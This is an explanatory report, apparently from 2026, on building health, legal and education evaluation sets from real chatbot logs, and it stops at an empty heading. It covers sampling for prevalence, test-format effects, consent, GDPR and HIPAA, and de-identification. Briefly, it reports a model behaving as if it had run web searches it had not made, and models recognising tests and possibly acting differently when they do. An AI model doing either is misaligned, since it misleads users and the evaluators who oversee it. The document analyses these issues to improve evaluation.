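# Building sector-specific AI evaluations from real user conversations: consent, privacy, representativeness, contamination and custody

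## What it means to test AI on real conversations

An AI evaluation tests how a model behaves by giving it a set of inputs and grading its responses. The inputs are usually exam questions, scenarios invented by researchers, or prompts picked for their difficulty. Companies that run chatbots store very large numbers of real conversations, in which people ask about their illnesses, leases and homework. Tests built from those conversations can show how a model behaves in actual use in one sector, such as health, law or education. But the conversations are private, and hardly anyone outside the companies can read them.

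A *production log* is the stored record of a conversation between a user and a deployed AI system. In an invented example, a parent tells a chatbot one weekday evening that they teach at the only primary school in a small town, and asks for help requesting leave to care for their four-year-old, who has a rare kidney disease. The chatbot drafts a letter. An hour later, in the same conversation, the parent writes that the child has a fever and had a spoonful of "the pink medicine" at six, and asks how much ibuprofen is safe now. The chatbot works out a dose from the child's age. That dose would suit a healthy four-year-old, but ibuprofen can harm diseased kidneys, and the pink medicine may already have been ibuprofen.

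An evaluator makes test material from this log by cutting it after a chosen user message, here the question about ibuprofen. The *prefix* is everything up to and including that message, and the *response* is whatever the model writes next. The evaluator can grade the response that the parent received, or use *replay*, which means giving the prefix to a different model and grading what that model writes. The *grader*, a person or another model, usually works from a *rubric*, a list of criteria with points attached. For this prefix, a response might earn five points for raising the kidney disease and three for asking what the pink medicine was, and lose eight for naming a dose without doing either. An *evaluation set* is a fixed collection of inputs together with a way of grading the responses. A *sector set* is an evaluation set that covers only one field, and the parent's question would belong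 in one for health.

### How often, how well, and which model

A regulator who heard about this conversation might ask how often the chatbot gives parents a dose that is dangerous for their child. They might also ask how good its advice on children's medicines is in hard cases, or whether a rival's chatbot would have done better. No single set of test conversations is right for answering all three questions.

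The *prevalence* of a behaviour is the share of conversations in which it occurs. Estimating it requires a large random sample of all the conversations at issue, including the dull ones, because they make up most of the denominator. If a failure occurs in a share p of conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once among n random ones is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which reaches 95% when p is about 3/n. Two OpenAI researchers, Sheahan and Carroll (2026), calculate in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that this rate is roughly 0.003% for a sample of 100,000. A sample that size will mostly miss rarer failures. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), also from OpenAI, give the example in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. By the same formula, a sample of a million has just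 under a one in ten chance of containing it.

That random sample would be close to useless for judging how well the chatbot handles sick children, because so few of the conversations would be about them. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) examined complete ChatGPT histories donated by users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. In India, 7.1% of conversations concerned health, and about 3% of those concerned someone who depended on the user. That is about two conversations in a thousand, and fewer still would involve medicines. Tests of professional quality therefore use cases that experts choose or write because they matter, especially hard ones, and the experts put their effort into the rubrics. OpenAI's HealthBench Professional is one such test. Its scores can't show how often something happens in real use, because the people who chose the cases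 also decided how many of each kind to include.

To compare two models, an evaluator has to give both the same conversation prefixes and use the same grader. Comparing failure rates from each product's own logs is unreliable because different people bring different questions to different products. In Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's data, among health conversations handled by a single model, the share with a high-risk response rose with each step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries. The newer models may have given worse advice, or people may have come to trust ChatGPT with more serious problems by the time those models arrived. An evaluator can't tell which from the logs alone, because no two models answered the same question.

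### Why other tests cannot measure prevalence

In 2026 Ramaswamy and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies, meaning that it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) traced this figure to 33 of 64 responses to four written cases, two of asthma and two of a dangerous complication of diabetes, each in 16 variants. The figure can't be read as the failure rate for emergencies that people bring to the chatbot, because nobody knows what share of real emergencies resemble those four cases.

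The format of the test also affected the result. The original study made the model answer with a letter from A to D. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave an asthma case of their own to five models, 25 times in each format. Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the right letter, but it recommended emergency care all 25 times when it could answer in prose. GPT-5.2 went from 4 correct answers to 25, and Gemini 3 Flash from 6 to 25, while two Claude models were right every time in both formats. But when the team ran the original study's 60 cases through six models, accuracy was higher in the exam format (81.8%) than with patient-style messages and prose answers (78.7%). So natural wording doesn't reliably help or hurt a model, but a score from one format can't be carried over to another, including from an exam to messages like those from the parent with the ibuprofen.

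Exam questions also leave out what users type. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK invented medical scenarios and had some of them consult a chatbot. When the models were given the full scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than a control group that used web search or any other method they chose. The researchers read 30 of the transcripts closely, and in 16 the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. The models' scores on matching medical exam questions were largely uncorrelated with people's results, and tests with another model playing the patient also predicted those results poorly. Part of the gap came from what people typed, though the models in the experiment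 (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are old now, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing information.

Tests written in advance also miss failures that no test writer imagines. They "can only test for issues we think to look for", as *Clio* (2024), Anthropic's paper about its tool for analysing usage, puts it. For instance, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 turned out to use its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had carried out a search, which a test writer would probably not have anticipated.

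Models can also recognise a test, and may behave differently when they do. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 label transcripts as real use or evaluation. It labelled 98.9–100% of the transcripts from conventional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. The clues were mostly in the format, such as exam-style phrasing or a request for a file called solution.py. None of the tests was medical, but a clinical question with four lettered options has a similar format.

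Real prompts don't show how often a model fails in ordinary use if they were selected for causing trouble. Suppose a company collects 200 conversations in which its old model recommended an unsafe dose to a parent, and its new model fails on 60 of them. That 30% isn't the new model's overall failure rate, because the set omits every conversation that the old model handled well, including any that the new model would now get wrong. Williams and colleagues tested the effect of this selection with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had previously led a model to misbehave. For kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, results on Challenging Prompts predicted the direction of the change in 54% of cases, barely better than chance, while replaying a random sample predicted it in 92%. The comparison covers only disallowed content,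 such as sexual or violent material, so it is unclear how far the result holds for medical advice. Provocative prompts are still useful for finding rare, severe failures, which a random sample tends to miss.

### Why outsiders lack the evidence

The evidence on prevalence is therefore in the production logs, which the companies hold. Sheahan and Carroll write that because the conversations are private, companies usually cannot share them with academics, safety organisations or independent researchers. Companies also cannot share them with each other, which makes it hard to compare rival models realistically.

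Privacy is a real reason for companies to restrict access to chat logs. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US non-profit organisation, favours more access for researchers, but its report *Grounding AI Policy* (2024) accepts that direct access to the logs can cause serious privacy problems. The report says companies also want to keep competitors from exploiting what the data reveal. Similarly, *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) says figures on where and how much people use AI may show rivals an opportunity. A count of parents asking about medicines, for example, would help a competitor decide whether to build a product for them.

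*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) argues that the firms best placed to see problems have economic and reputational incentives to play them down, and that disclosure may expose these firms to liability. If the child in the example fell ill, the log would be evidence. The paper also reports that, among safety and reliability papers from 2020 to early 2025, only 4% of those from companies and 6% of those from universities dealt with high-stakes matters such as medicine, finance or misinformation. Academics have no product to protect, so incentives can't fully explain the low figures, and lack of data is another plausible reason.

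Outsiders have some partial ways around the problem. They can send questions to a model through its API, the interface that programmers use. But *Challenges of Auditing* (2026) points out that the instructions, context, tools and safeguards around a model may differ between the API, ChatGPT and ChatGPT Health, even for the same question and the same model version. A researcher who sends the parent's question through the API may therefore end up grading an answer that no parent would see. Outsiders can also pool conversations that users have agreed to share. Guo, in *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*, describes one recent attempt, the AI Observatory, which combined seven existing datasets to get 24,521 conversations from about 5,000 users, compared with the roughly 1.3 million conversations that Williams and colleagues had while working inside OpenAI.

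Outsiders can also ask users for their chat histories. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella obtained 15,555 health conversations from 1,252 people this way. Their estimate is rough, but it is based on real conversations and is the closest that outsiders have come to answering the regulator's question about frequency. A model scored the safety of each response from 1 to 7. About one conversation in five contained a response that scored 3 or lower, the study's threshold for high risk, and unsafe advice on medication or dosage was among the recurring faults. The participants came from a paid-task website and do not represent their countries, and no clinician graded the responses. One author read 128 of the high-risk conversations and found a concrete fault in every one. This gives some assurance that the model was right about the conversations it flagged, but it doesn't show how many unsafe responses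 the model missed.

Companies have started to allow a little access themselves. In 2026 Anthropic let a Stanford lab, an Oxford lab and METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates advanced models, design their own studies of roughly 250,000 conversations each. The researchers could publish unwelcome findings, though Anthropic kept the right to review their work for privacy, accuracy, confidential information and anything that could help people misuse the product. None of the researchers saw the conversations. In the Stanford study, *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), Anthropic ran the analysis with its own tool and, before sharing the data, removed fewer than 5% of the conversations for breaking its usage policies. In a study like this, Anthropic's model, Claude, answers the researchers' questions about each conversation, and the researchers receive categories and percentages. They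 could learn what share of users ask about a child's medicine but couldn't open a parent's log to check the dose. Anthropic acknowledges that mistakes in the categories are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists as unsolved the problem of how to give outside assessors deeper access without exposing private material or trade secrets.

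### Four requirements, and a conflict between two of them

Anyone who builds a health test set from logs like the parent's has to meet four requirements. The first is permission, because the parent typed those messages to get help and may not have agreed to any other use. The second is privacy, which means that a stranger who reads the test item should not be able to work out who wrote it. The third is fidelity to real use, both in the wording of each conversation and in the mix of conversations. The fourth is that the test material must be absent from the model's training data. If the model was trained on this conversation along with a good answer, a high score might reflect only memorization.

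Protecting the parent's privacy can make the log less useful as a test. The parent gave no name, but the town has one primary school, and probably only one of its teachers has a four-year-old with a rare kidney disease. A neighbour would recognise the family at once. An evaluator can delete the school and the town with little effect on the test. But the disease, which also helps identify the family, is the reason the answer was dangerous. Without it, the grader would see an ordinary dose for a healthy child. Changing it to "a kidney problem" makes the family harder to identify and still lets the grader see the danger, but the grader can't then assess advice that depends on the particular disease.

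A grader can miss risks that depend on who the user is. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella had the same responses scored twice, the second time with a profile of what each user had revealed in earlier conversations, such as chronic illnesses and family circumstances. With the profiles, the share rated high-risk rose by 13–17 percentage points, and about one in four conversations that had looked safe now looked unsafe for the person asking. Some of the rise may be because the list of vulnerabilities primed the judge to find risks. The change was largest for conversations about fitness, which went from among the safest to among the riskiest.

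## Consent: what users have agreed to

Companies and researchers use "consent" for several arrangements, some of which require no action from the user. The weakest is *notice*, in which a company tells users what it may do with their conversations and the users keep chatting. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) compared five consumer chatbots and found that only Google's Gemini warns people in its interface not to type anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. The parent who asked about ibuprofen could have read such a warning and continued, but someone with a feverish child and an urgent question has hardly agreed to let the conversation be used as test material. Under an *opt-out*, the company uses conversations unless the user changes a setting, which is how most consumer chatbots handle training.

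An *opt-in to research* requires people to agree before researchers study their conversations, and the researchers normally keep the text private. Participants in Bean and colleagues' UK experiment gave this kind of consent, though they revealed little about themselves because they were typing about invented illnesses. An *opt-in to public release* goes much further, because anyone may then read and copy the text.

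WildChat is the best-known dataset with that kind of consent. Its makers offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and datasets, and users explicitly agreed in return that their transcripts could be collected and published in de-identified form. Sheahan and Carroll, who used WildChat as a public stand-in for OpenAI's private logs, describe it as one million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. The released data also include users' country, state and scrambled IP addresses. Some users may have agreed mainly to avoid paying for GPT-4. Users also agreed before typing anything, so someone who accepted the terms to translate an email might have asked about a rash three weeks later.

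In *data donation*, as CDT defines it, users voluntarily share data about their activity on a service to help researchers with a specific goal. They usually decide after the conversation, so the parent could reread the exchange about the fever first. CDT describes three routes. A company can build an interface through which researchers fetch a user's chats with the user's permission, but the company decides what they may fetch. Users can download their own history and pass it on, though of the five services CDT checked in August 2024, only ChatGPT allowed this. Researchers can also write a browser extension that records what the user sees, but they risk a lawsuit and having to rewrite the extension whenever the company redesigns its site. Donors tend to be unusually willing and technically able, which biases the sample. Downloads can also include more than people mean to give, so a parent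 who wants to donate one exchange about ibuprofen may also send a year of messages about money and marriage.

### What the privacy settings control

Christakis recorded the settings of the five services as they stood in February 2026.

| Service | Training on consumer chats | Cost of opting out | What opting out does not stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | On by default | None stated; history stays | Training on a whole conversation if the user clicks thumbs up or down |
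| Gemini | On while "Keep Activity" is on | New chats no longer stay in the user's history | Use of chats on which the user gives feedback |
| Claude | On by default since September 2025 | None stated; storage falls from five years to 30 days | Use of chats that safety classifiers flag |
| Grok | On by default | None stated; access continues | Training on a whole conversation if the user clicks thumbs up or down |
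| DeepSeek | Policy allows it; default unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

The exception for feedback matters for evaluation because a thumbs-down often marks a failure that a test writer would want to include. If the parent had opted out of training on ChatGPT but clicked thumbs-down on the bad dose, OpenAI could train on the entire conversation, including the letter about the school and the kidney disease from an hour earlier.

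None of these settings mentions evaluation. According to Christakis, companies use the phrase "help improve" for at least four practices: training future models on conversations, adjusting models after their main training, building systems that detect abuse, and general product work such as debugging. Evaluation could fall under any of them, so a user can't tell from the switch's label whether turning it off keeps a conversation out of a test set.

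Few users seem to have thought closely about what they have agreed to. Christakis found no large representative study of what people believe happens to their chats, and the evidence he cites is patchy. In a 2024 Consumer Reports survey of more than 2,000 US adults, 45% thought chatbot companies should never store health information, and under 29% accepted the use of chats for training. In a Deloitte survey from the same year, 62% of people who used generative AI were willing to discuss personal medical matters with a chatbot. In a UK study, 76% of chatbot users lacked a basic understanding of the privacy risks. These figures don't concern testing, and someone who objects to training might welcome a test of whether the chatbot recommends dangerous doses. Still, they make it hard to assume that users who leave a setting unchanged have made a decision about it.

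In a shorter article, *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, Christakis proposes a "Sealed Mode" for health conversations, with no training, no advertising and very little human access. People who confide in chatbots would probably like it. But it would also make the conversations most needed to evaluate health AI unavailable, unless Christakis's narrow safety exceptions were written to include evaluation.

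### Does permission to improve a model cover testing it?

A company that wants to build test sets from its logs could argue as follows:

1. The user has permitted the company to use conversations to improve its models.
2. A company can't improve a model without finding out where it fails, and it finds out by testing.
3. Permission for a purpose extends to the steps that the purpose requires, as long as they expose the user to nothing worse than the user has already accepted.
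4. Testing exposes the user to less than training does, because a test leaves the model unchanged, so the model can't later repeat the conversation to a stranger.
5. Therefore the user has permitted the company to test models on the conversation.

The link between testing and improvement is sound, but the claim that a user gave permission is much weaker when the user only left a default setting unchanged. That claim is stronger for Claude's users than for most, because Anthropic shows new users the choice when they sign up.

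The claim that testing exposes people less than training is only partly right, because an evaluation set keeps each conversation whole in a file that people open repeatedly. A doctor who writes the rubric for the ibuprofen question, for example, reads about the family. Training mixes a conversation with a huge amount of other text, and Christakis found few documented cases of a mainstream chatbot revealing somebody's private chat. Christakis also lists datasets used by evaluators among the ways a chat's contents could leak immediately, without any training.

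If testing is part of improvement, a company's tests should exclude conversations from users who opted out. But most providers reserve the right to use those conversations for safety purposes, so a company could include them by describing the same test as safety work. It can't fairly do that while counting the test as improvement for users who agreed.

The strength of the argument depends on who will see the conversation, and it is strongest for an internal safety check. For their comparison with WildChat, Sheahan and Carroll used de-identified production logs, used a model for grading, and published only rates and statistical comparisons. The text did not leave OpenAI. Many parents would presumably want the company to know how often its chatbot gives a dangerous dose, and the check exposes their conversations little more than they already are.

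If the company passes a test set to an outside auditor, someone new reads the conversation, which the parent had no hint of from the words "improve the model". The company can reply that it already sends chats to cloud hosts and contract reviewers. Under Article 28 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, such contractors may use the data only on the company's instructions. An auditor could accept the same terms, but would then not be very independent. An auditor who decides alone what to test becomes legally responsible for the data and needs their own legal ground for using it, so they can rely less on the company's permission.

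The argument fails for a published benchmark. Publication exposes the parent to every future reader, which is far worse than anything they accepted by leaving a training setting on, and it can't be undone. The company also doesn't need to publish the conversation to improve its model. To publish it, the company would need the kind of agreement that WildChat's users gave.

### What European and American law add

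Consent is one of six legal grounds for using personal data under the GDPR, and a company may choose another, such as its "legitimate interests". Whichever it chooses, Article 5 imposes *purpose limitation*, under which the company must collect data for specified and explicit purposes and may not later use them in ways incompatible with those purposes. Article 6 lists what to weigh when a company considers a new purpose: how closely it relates to the old one, the context in which people gave the data, how sensitive the data are, what could happen to the people concerned, and what safeguards exist. Checking whether answers were safe is close to the purpose of answering, and an internal check has few consequences for the family, but publishing the conversation could have serious ones. The health details are sensitive, which counts against the company in both cases.

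Article 5 of the GDPR treats reusing personal data for scientific research as compatible with the purpose the data were collected for, provided the researchers apply the safeguards in Article 89. These require them to use data that no longer identify anyone whenever the research allows it. Under one of the regulation's explanatory recitals, "research" should be read broadly and includes privately funded work. A company could therefore present a study of how chatbots handle children's medicines as research, but it would be harder to present a routine check before each release that way.

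Compatibility is not enough for health data, however. Article 9 forbids their use unless one of its listed exceptions applies, and legitimate interests aren't among them. The exceptions that best fit an evaluation set are the person's explicit consent and scientific research under an EU or national law with specific safeguards. Leaving a setting unchanged does not count as explicit consent. A European evaluator would therefore probably need the parent's explicit consent or a research law that covers the project. Neither would be needed if the log were truly anonymous, but that is hard to achieve when it describes a rare disease.

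HIPAA, the US federal law on the privacy of medical records, usually doesn't provide similar protection when a company offers a chatbot directly to the public, though American users might expect it to. The law applies to health insurers, clearinghouses that process medical claims, doctors and hospitals that bill electronically, and firms that handle patient data for any of them. It would cover the parent's question if the parent typed it into a chatbot that a hospital ran for its patients.

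The HIPAA rules let a hospital use patients' records without asking them to assess and improve its own care, provided that producing generalisable knowledge isn't the main aim. Internal safety checks and published benchmarks differ in roughly the same way. The comparison is limited because a hospital's patients have a legal right to confidentiality that most chatbot users lack.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *People-First Chatbot Act* (2026), which Representatives Valerie Foushee and Greg Casar introduced on 9 July as H.R. 9619, would require real consent for training. It grew out of a model bill that EPIC (2026), a US privacy organisation, wrote with the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay. The bill is still a proposal. The bill tracker wtfvote.us, in *To require artificial intelligence chatbot providers to provide data privacy and security* (2026),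 lists its latest action as referral to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce on the day it was introduced.

Under the bill, a company could train on an adult's chats only if the adult specifically agreed to a standalone request, and refusing would have to be as easy as accepting. Agreeing to broad terms of use would not count. The bill's definition of training excludes "testing to identify risks of harm to a user", so OpenAI could run its safety check on the parent's log without asking.

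The rules on sharing are stricter. The bill bans the sale of chat logs, and its definition of a sale seems to include making a user's messages available to a third party even without payment. It exempts contractors who process the data on the company's behalf. Read literally, the ban would stop a company from giving the parent's messages to the public, or to an auditor who isn't working on its behalf, unless the parent had told it to. Removing names might not help, because the bill excludes de-identified data from its definition of personal data but may still count them as a user's input. If Congress wants outsiders to check chatbots on real conversations, it should probably add an exception for them.

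Other proposals may change the rules on using these conversations. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states, and Ofonagoro (2026), in *US Lawmakers Seek Ban on Selling AI Chatbot Health Data*, reports a federal proposal to ban the sale of health and location data that people enter into AI systems. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, warns that rules about inputs and outputs may miss data used between the two, such as stored facts about the user that a chatbot looks up before it answers. A full log of the ibuprofen question could therefore contain things the parent typed months earlier in other conversations, and consent to use one conversation wouldn't clearly cover them.

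### When the user cannot consent for everyone

Suppose a nurse pastes a patient's notes into a personal chatbot account and asks for a summary. The nurse may have agreed to every use of the conversation, including public release, but the patient hasn't agreed to any and probably doesn't know about it. Users often type in other people's private information deliberately. Christakis discusses the capture of other people's information as a problem of voice modes, since a typed prompt contains only what the user chooses to enter, but the user's choice isn't the other person's consent. The parent also entered someone else's information, though a parent can usually make that decision for a four-year-old.

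In Europe, Article 9 protects the patient's health data no matter who typed them. In the US, the nurse's hospital may have broken HIPAA, but the law probably doesn't cover the chatbot company, which has no contract with the hospital. The patient has little chance of fixing this. OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* explains how people can ask the company to keep certain personal information out of ChatGPT's answers, but a patient would first have to suspect a problem, and a request about answers might not remove the notes from a test set. An evaluator should leave this log out, even though a test of professional use needs questions from nurses and doctors at work.

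When the user is a child, a parent may have to give consent. Under Article 8 of the GDPR, children can consent to online services themselves from age 16, or from as young as 13 where a country has lowered the age. Below that age, a parent must agree. The stricter U.S. House of Representatives bill would ban training on the chats of anyone the company knows or should know is under 18, and would require a parent's consent to process those chats at all. The bill exempts safety testing from its definition of training, but not from the consent requirement. Read literally, it would stop a company from examining a 15-year-old's conversations for signs of danger until a parent agreed, although it also orders monthly checks for risks such as suicide attempts and emotional dependence. Some of the children most at risk are hiding things from their parents, so a test set built only with parental consent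 would tend to miss them.

An employee may upload a confidential merger plan that contains little or no personal data. De-identification would remove any names but leave the confidential business information. Business versions of chatbots usually come with a contract that keeps the company's data out of training by default, but an employee who uses a personal account bypasses it. Since January 2026, the terms of the social network X, which offers Grok, have given it a licence to use people's prompts "for any purpose", but an employee can't grant a licence to a document that belongs to the employer. Anyone who builds a sector set for law or finance therefore has to screen for confidential business material as well as names. A model or a clerk may not recognise that material without knowing what is already public.

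### Withdrawal after publication

Suppose the parent agreed to public release in March and changes their mind in June. The GDPR lets people withdraw consent at any time, though withdrawal doesn't make earlier uses unlawful. If an organisation must erase data it has published, Article 17 requires it to take reasonable steps to tell others who hold copies. There is an exception where erasure would seriously impair research, but losing one conversation out of thousands seldom ruins a test. In practice, the publisher can delete its own copy but cannot reach most of the people who downloaded the file. Similarly, when a Claude user turns off training, Anthropic stops using new chats for future models, but models already trained stay as they are.

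Maintainers can at least keep good records. *sharetrawl*, a dataset of shared chatbot conversations, has a procedure for removal requests. Its maintainers also publish a list of hashes (short codes computed from web addresses) for the conversations they have released, including ones they later withdrew. Anyone who has a conversation's address can compute its hash and check whether the conversation was released, but the list doesn't reveal the addresses.

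Each removal also changes the test, so a model that scored 70% in March and one that scored 72% in July may have answered different questions. If the maintainers keep every model's result on every item, they can recalculate the March score without the parent's conversation and compare the two models fairly.

When a parent asks for a conversation to be deleted, the evaluation's builders have to find it. If they destroyed every link between conversations and accounts to protect the family, they won't know which one to delete. A list matching names to conversations would solve this, but anyone who stole it could identify everybody in the dataset. The builders could instead give each contributor a random code when they consent, and store the code with the conversation but no name. The parent could then have the conversation deleted by quoting the code, provided they had kept it.

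## De-identification: removing names and what still identifies people

Suppose the parent agrees to let evaluators publish the conversation about ibuprofen, provided that no stranger can tell who wrote it. Someone then has to decide what to remove. A *direct identifier*, such as a name, phone number or email address, points to one person by itself. A *quasi-identifier* can identify someone only in combination with other details. The parent's job, town and sick child together identify the parent. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, gives another example in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). Many people on a street are wearing black suits and many are walking dogs, but only one person is doing both, so the combination identifies that person.

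*Redaction* means deleting or masking words, such as by replacing a name with asterisks. *Pseudonymisation* means replacing names with codes while somebody keeps the key that links the codes to the names. *De-identification* means removing or changing details that could show who a record is about, whether or not this works. *Anonymisation* means de-identification that has worked, so that nobody who might get the data has a realistic chance of identifying anyone in it. The EDPB tells companies not to call data "de-identified" while people are still identifiable, but American health law has its own definition of the word.

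### The legal tests

HIPAA gives hospitals two ways to de-identify a record. Under *Safe Harbor*, the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, phone numbers, dates more precise than a year and most places smaller than a state. It also must not know that the remaining information could identify the patient. Under *Expert Determination*, a qualified expert concludes that the risk of an expected recipient identifying the patient is very small, and documents why.

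An evaluator working with consumer chat logs could adopt these tests voluntarily. Safe Harbor would remove the school's name and the town from the parent's log. It would leave the parent's job and the diagnosis, which are not on its list, and the child's age, because it restricts only ages of 90 and over. But the list ends with a catch-all for unique characteristics, and an evaluator who realised that the disease identified the family could not honestly use Safe Harbor.

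The GDPR has no list of identifiers to remove. It treats data as anonymous if nobody can identify the people in them by means "reasonably likely to be used", taking account of cost, time and available technology. According to the EDPB, the chance of identification must be insignificant in reality, but not necessarily zero. A method of identification might not count if it would take disproportionate effort or if the law forbids it. A recipient's contractual promise not to identify anyone carries less weight than a legal ban, and the EDPB warns against relying on a recipient's lack of motive. The test covers everyone in the dataset, so one recognisable family would bring a file of 10,000 conversations under the GDPR unless the company handled that family's conversation separately.

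The same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. The Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed this in EDPS v SRB (*Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P*, 2025). The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular Español and sent some of them to the auditing firm Deloitte. The privacy blog datenschutz notizen explains that the SRB had replaced the names with random codes that only it could link back. The Court held that an opinion relates to the person who expresses it, but that coded comments are not always personal data for a recipient who can't identify the people who wrote them. It also held that the SRB had to tell those people who would receive their comments, whether or not Deloitte could identify them, because the SRB itself could when it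 collected the comments. The Court sent the case back to the lower court. The ruling concerned a regulation for EU institutions, but the GDPR defines personal data in the same words, as the law firm Baker Botts notes in *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation*.

An AI company could therefore send coded chat logs to an independent auditor for whom they are not personal data, but it would still have to tell users that an auditor may receive them. If the auditor works on the company's instructions, the EDPB would judge the logs from the company's position, and they would remain personal data for both the company and the auditor. Replacing names with codes also leaves other identifying details in the text. An auditor who read about a teacher at the only primary school in a named town could find the family without the key that links codes to names.

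The European Commission proposed a narrower definition of personal data in its Digital Omnibus package in November 2025, but the member states rejected it. Tar (2026), in *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise*, describes their September alternative, which would keep the general definition but state that pseudonymised data are not personal for an organisation that cannot identify the individual. According to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the position they agreed in October keeps the definition and adds an amendment on pseudonymisation. The European Parliament had not yet settled its position, so the law had not changed.

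### Counting the people who fit a description

A few ordinary details can narrow a large group to one person. Suppose a log never names its author but shows a speech therapist in a particular region who has psoriasis and three children. In this invented country there are 8,000 speech therapists. If 1 in 40 lives in the region, 200 remain. If 1 in 50 has psoriasis, 4 remain, and if 1 in 10 has three children, the expected number is 0.4:

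8,000 × 1/40 × 1/50 × 1/10 = 0.4

At least one person fits, because somebody wrote the log. The 0.4 is roughly the number of other therapists expected to fit by chance. There is about a 67% chance that no other therapist fits, and a searcher who could list everyone who fitted and picked one at random would be right about 82% of the time.

This multiplication assumes that the details are independent, for example that a therapist's region is unrelated to their chance of having psoriasis. If psoriasis were five times as common among therapists in that region, 20 people would remain after the third step and 2 at the end. The calculation also assumes that the searcher can check every detail. Clinics list their therapists online, but few people disclose a skin condition publicly. A stranger might be unable to narrow the list below 200 names, while a colleague who knew about the psoriasis could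 identify the therapist immediately.

*K-anonymity* is a rule for preventing this in tables. A table is k-anonymous if at least k rows share every combination of quasi-identifiers that appears in it. With k set to 5, someone who knows a patient's age, region and job still finds at least five matching rows. The data holder achieves this by making values coarser, such as by replacing a birth date with a ten-year age band, and by dropping rows that remain unusual. A well-known gap in the rule is that if all five rows list the same illness, the searcher learns the patient's illness without knowing which row is the patient's.

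K-anonymity doesn't work on free text because somebody has to decide in advance which columns are quasi-identifiers, and a conversation has no columns. *A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) points out that quasi-identifiers are hard to define consistently in text because people can express the same fact in many ways. Almost any remark might be one. A long conversation usually contains a combination of facts that no other conversation shares, and to find four others like the parent's, an evaluator might have to reduce it to "someone asked about a medicine". Such a conversation also fails one of the EDPB's three criteria for anonymity, that no unique combination of attributes relates to a single individual. To call it anonymous, the company would have to show that nobody could link it to a person, which may still be possible.

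### What automatic redaction leaves in

Redaction software missed some identifying details in the public WildChat dataset. *WildFeedback* (2024) reports that the dataset's creators used Microsoft's Presidio tool and custom rules to remove names, phone numbers, email addresses, card numbers and web addresses in at least ten languages. *WildChat* (2024) said that these removals, along with scrambled IP addresses and locations no finer than a state, made it infeasible to trace a conversation to its author.

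*Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) then checked 5,000 of the English conversations, with no more than one from each scrambled address. A second commercial detector found personal details in over 70% of them. GPT-4 labelled almost 15% as containing a sensitive topic that these detectors don't look for, such as drug use or sexual preferences, and 4.1% as concerning healthcare. Personal details appeared in 48% of translation requests, presumably because people paste in whole letters and documents. One string that the detector labelled as a passport number was a real passport number.

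The 70% figure overstates the danger. The detector mistook pieces of computer code for web addresses, and many of the names came from stories and may have been fictional. Free access without an account may also have attracted people with something to hide. But when the researchers checked the rarer categories by hand, including email and street addresses, they found that nearly all the labels were right and that many of the details belonged to real people. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) recounts that WildChat's makers took steps to remove more personal information after the researchers reported the problem.

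The scrambled IP addresses create a different problem. The same address always produces the same code, so readers can guess which conversations came from one person. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) used the codes, with country and state, to follow users over time, though it treats the results with caution. In the speech therapist's case, a reader could piece together the job, the illness and the three children from three conversations that are each harmless alone.

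Xin and colleagues tested how well redaction stops someone who knows a few facts about a person from finding that person's record. They gave a search program three reworded facts from a record and had it look for the redacted version. After Microsoft's Azure tool had removed personal details, the program still found the right WildChat conversation 82% of the time, compared with 97% for unredacted text. For patient descriptions from medical exam questions, the rates were 79% with redaction and 92% without. A stronger method, in which GPT-4o repeatedly guessed the patient's attributes and rewrote the text to hide them, lowered the medical figure to 54%.

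The paper's best-known figure is that 74% of the information in the medical descriptions survived the Azure tool. The untouched text scored only 85% by the same measure, so the tool removed rather little. The tests involved matching records, and nobody found a patient's name. The searcher knew that the person was in the dataset and had three correct facts about them, which fits a colleague or former partner better than a stranger.

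### Searches by AI agents

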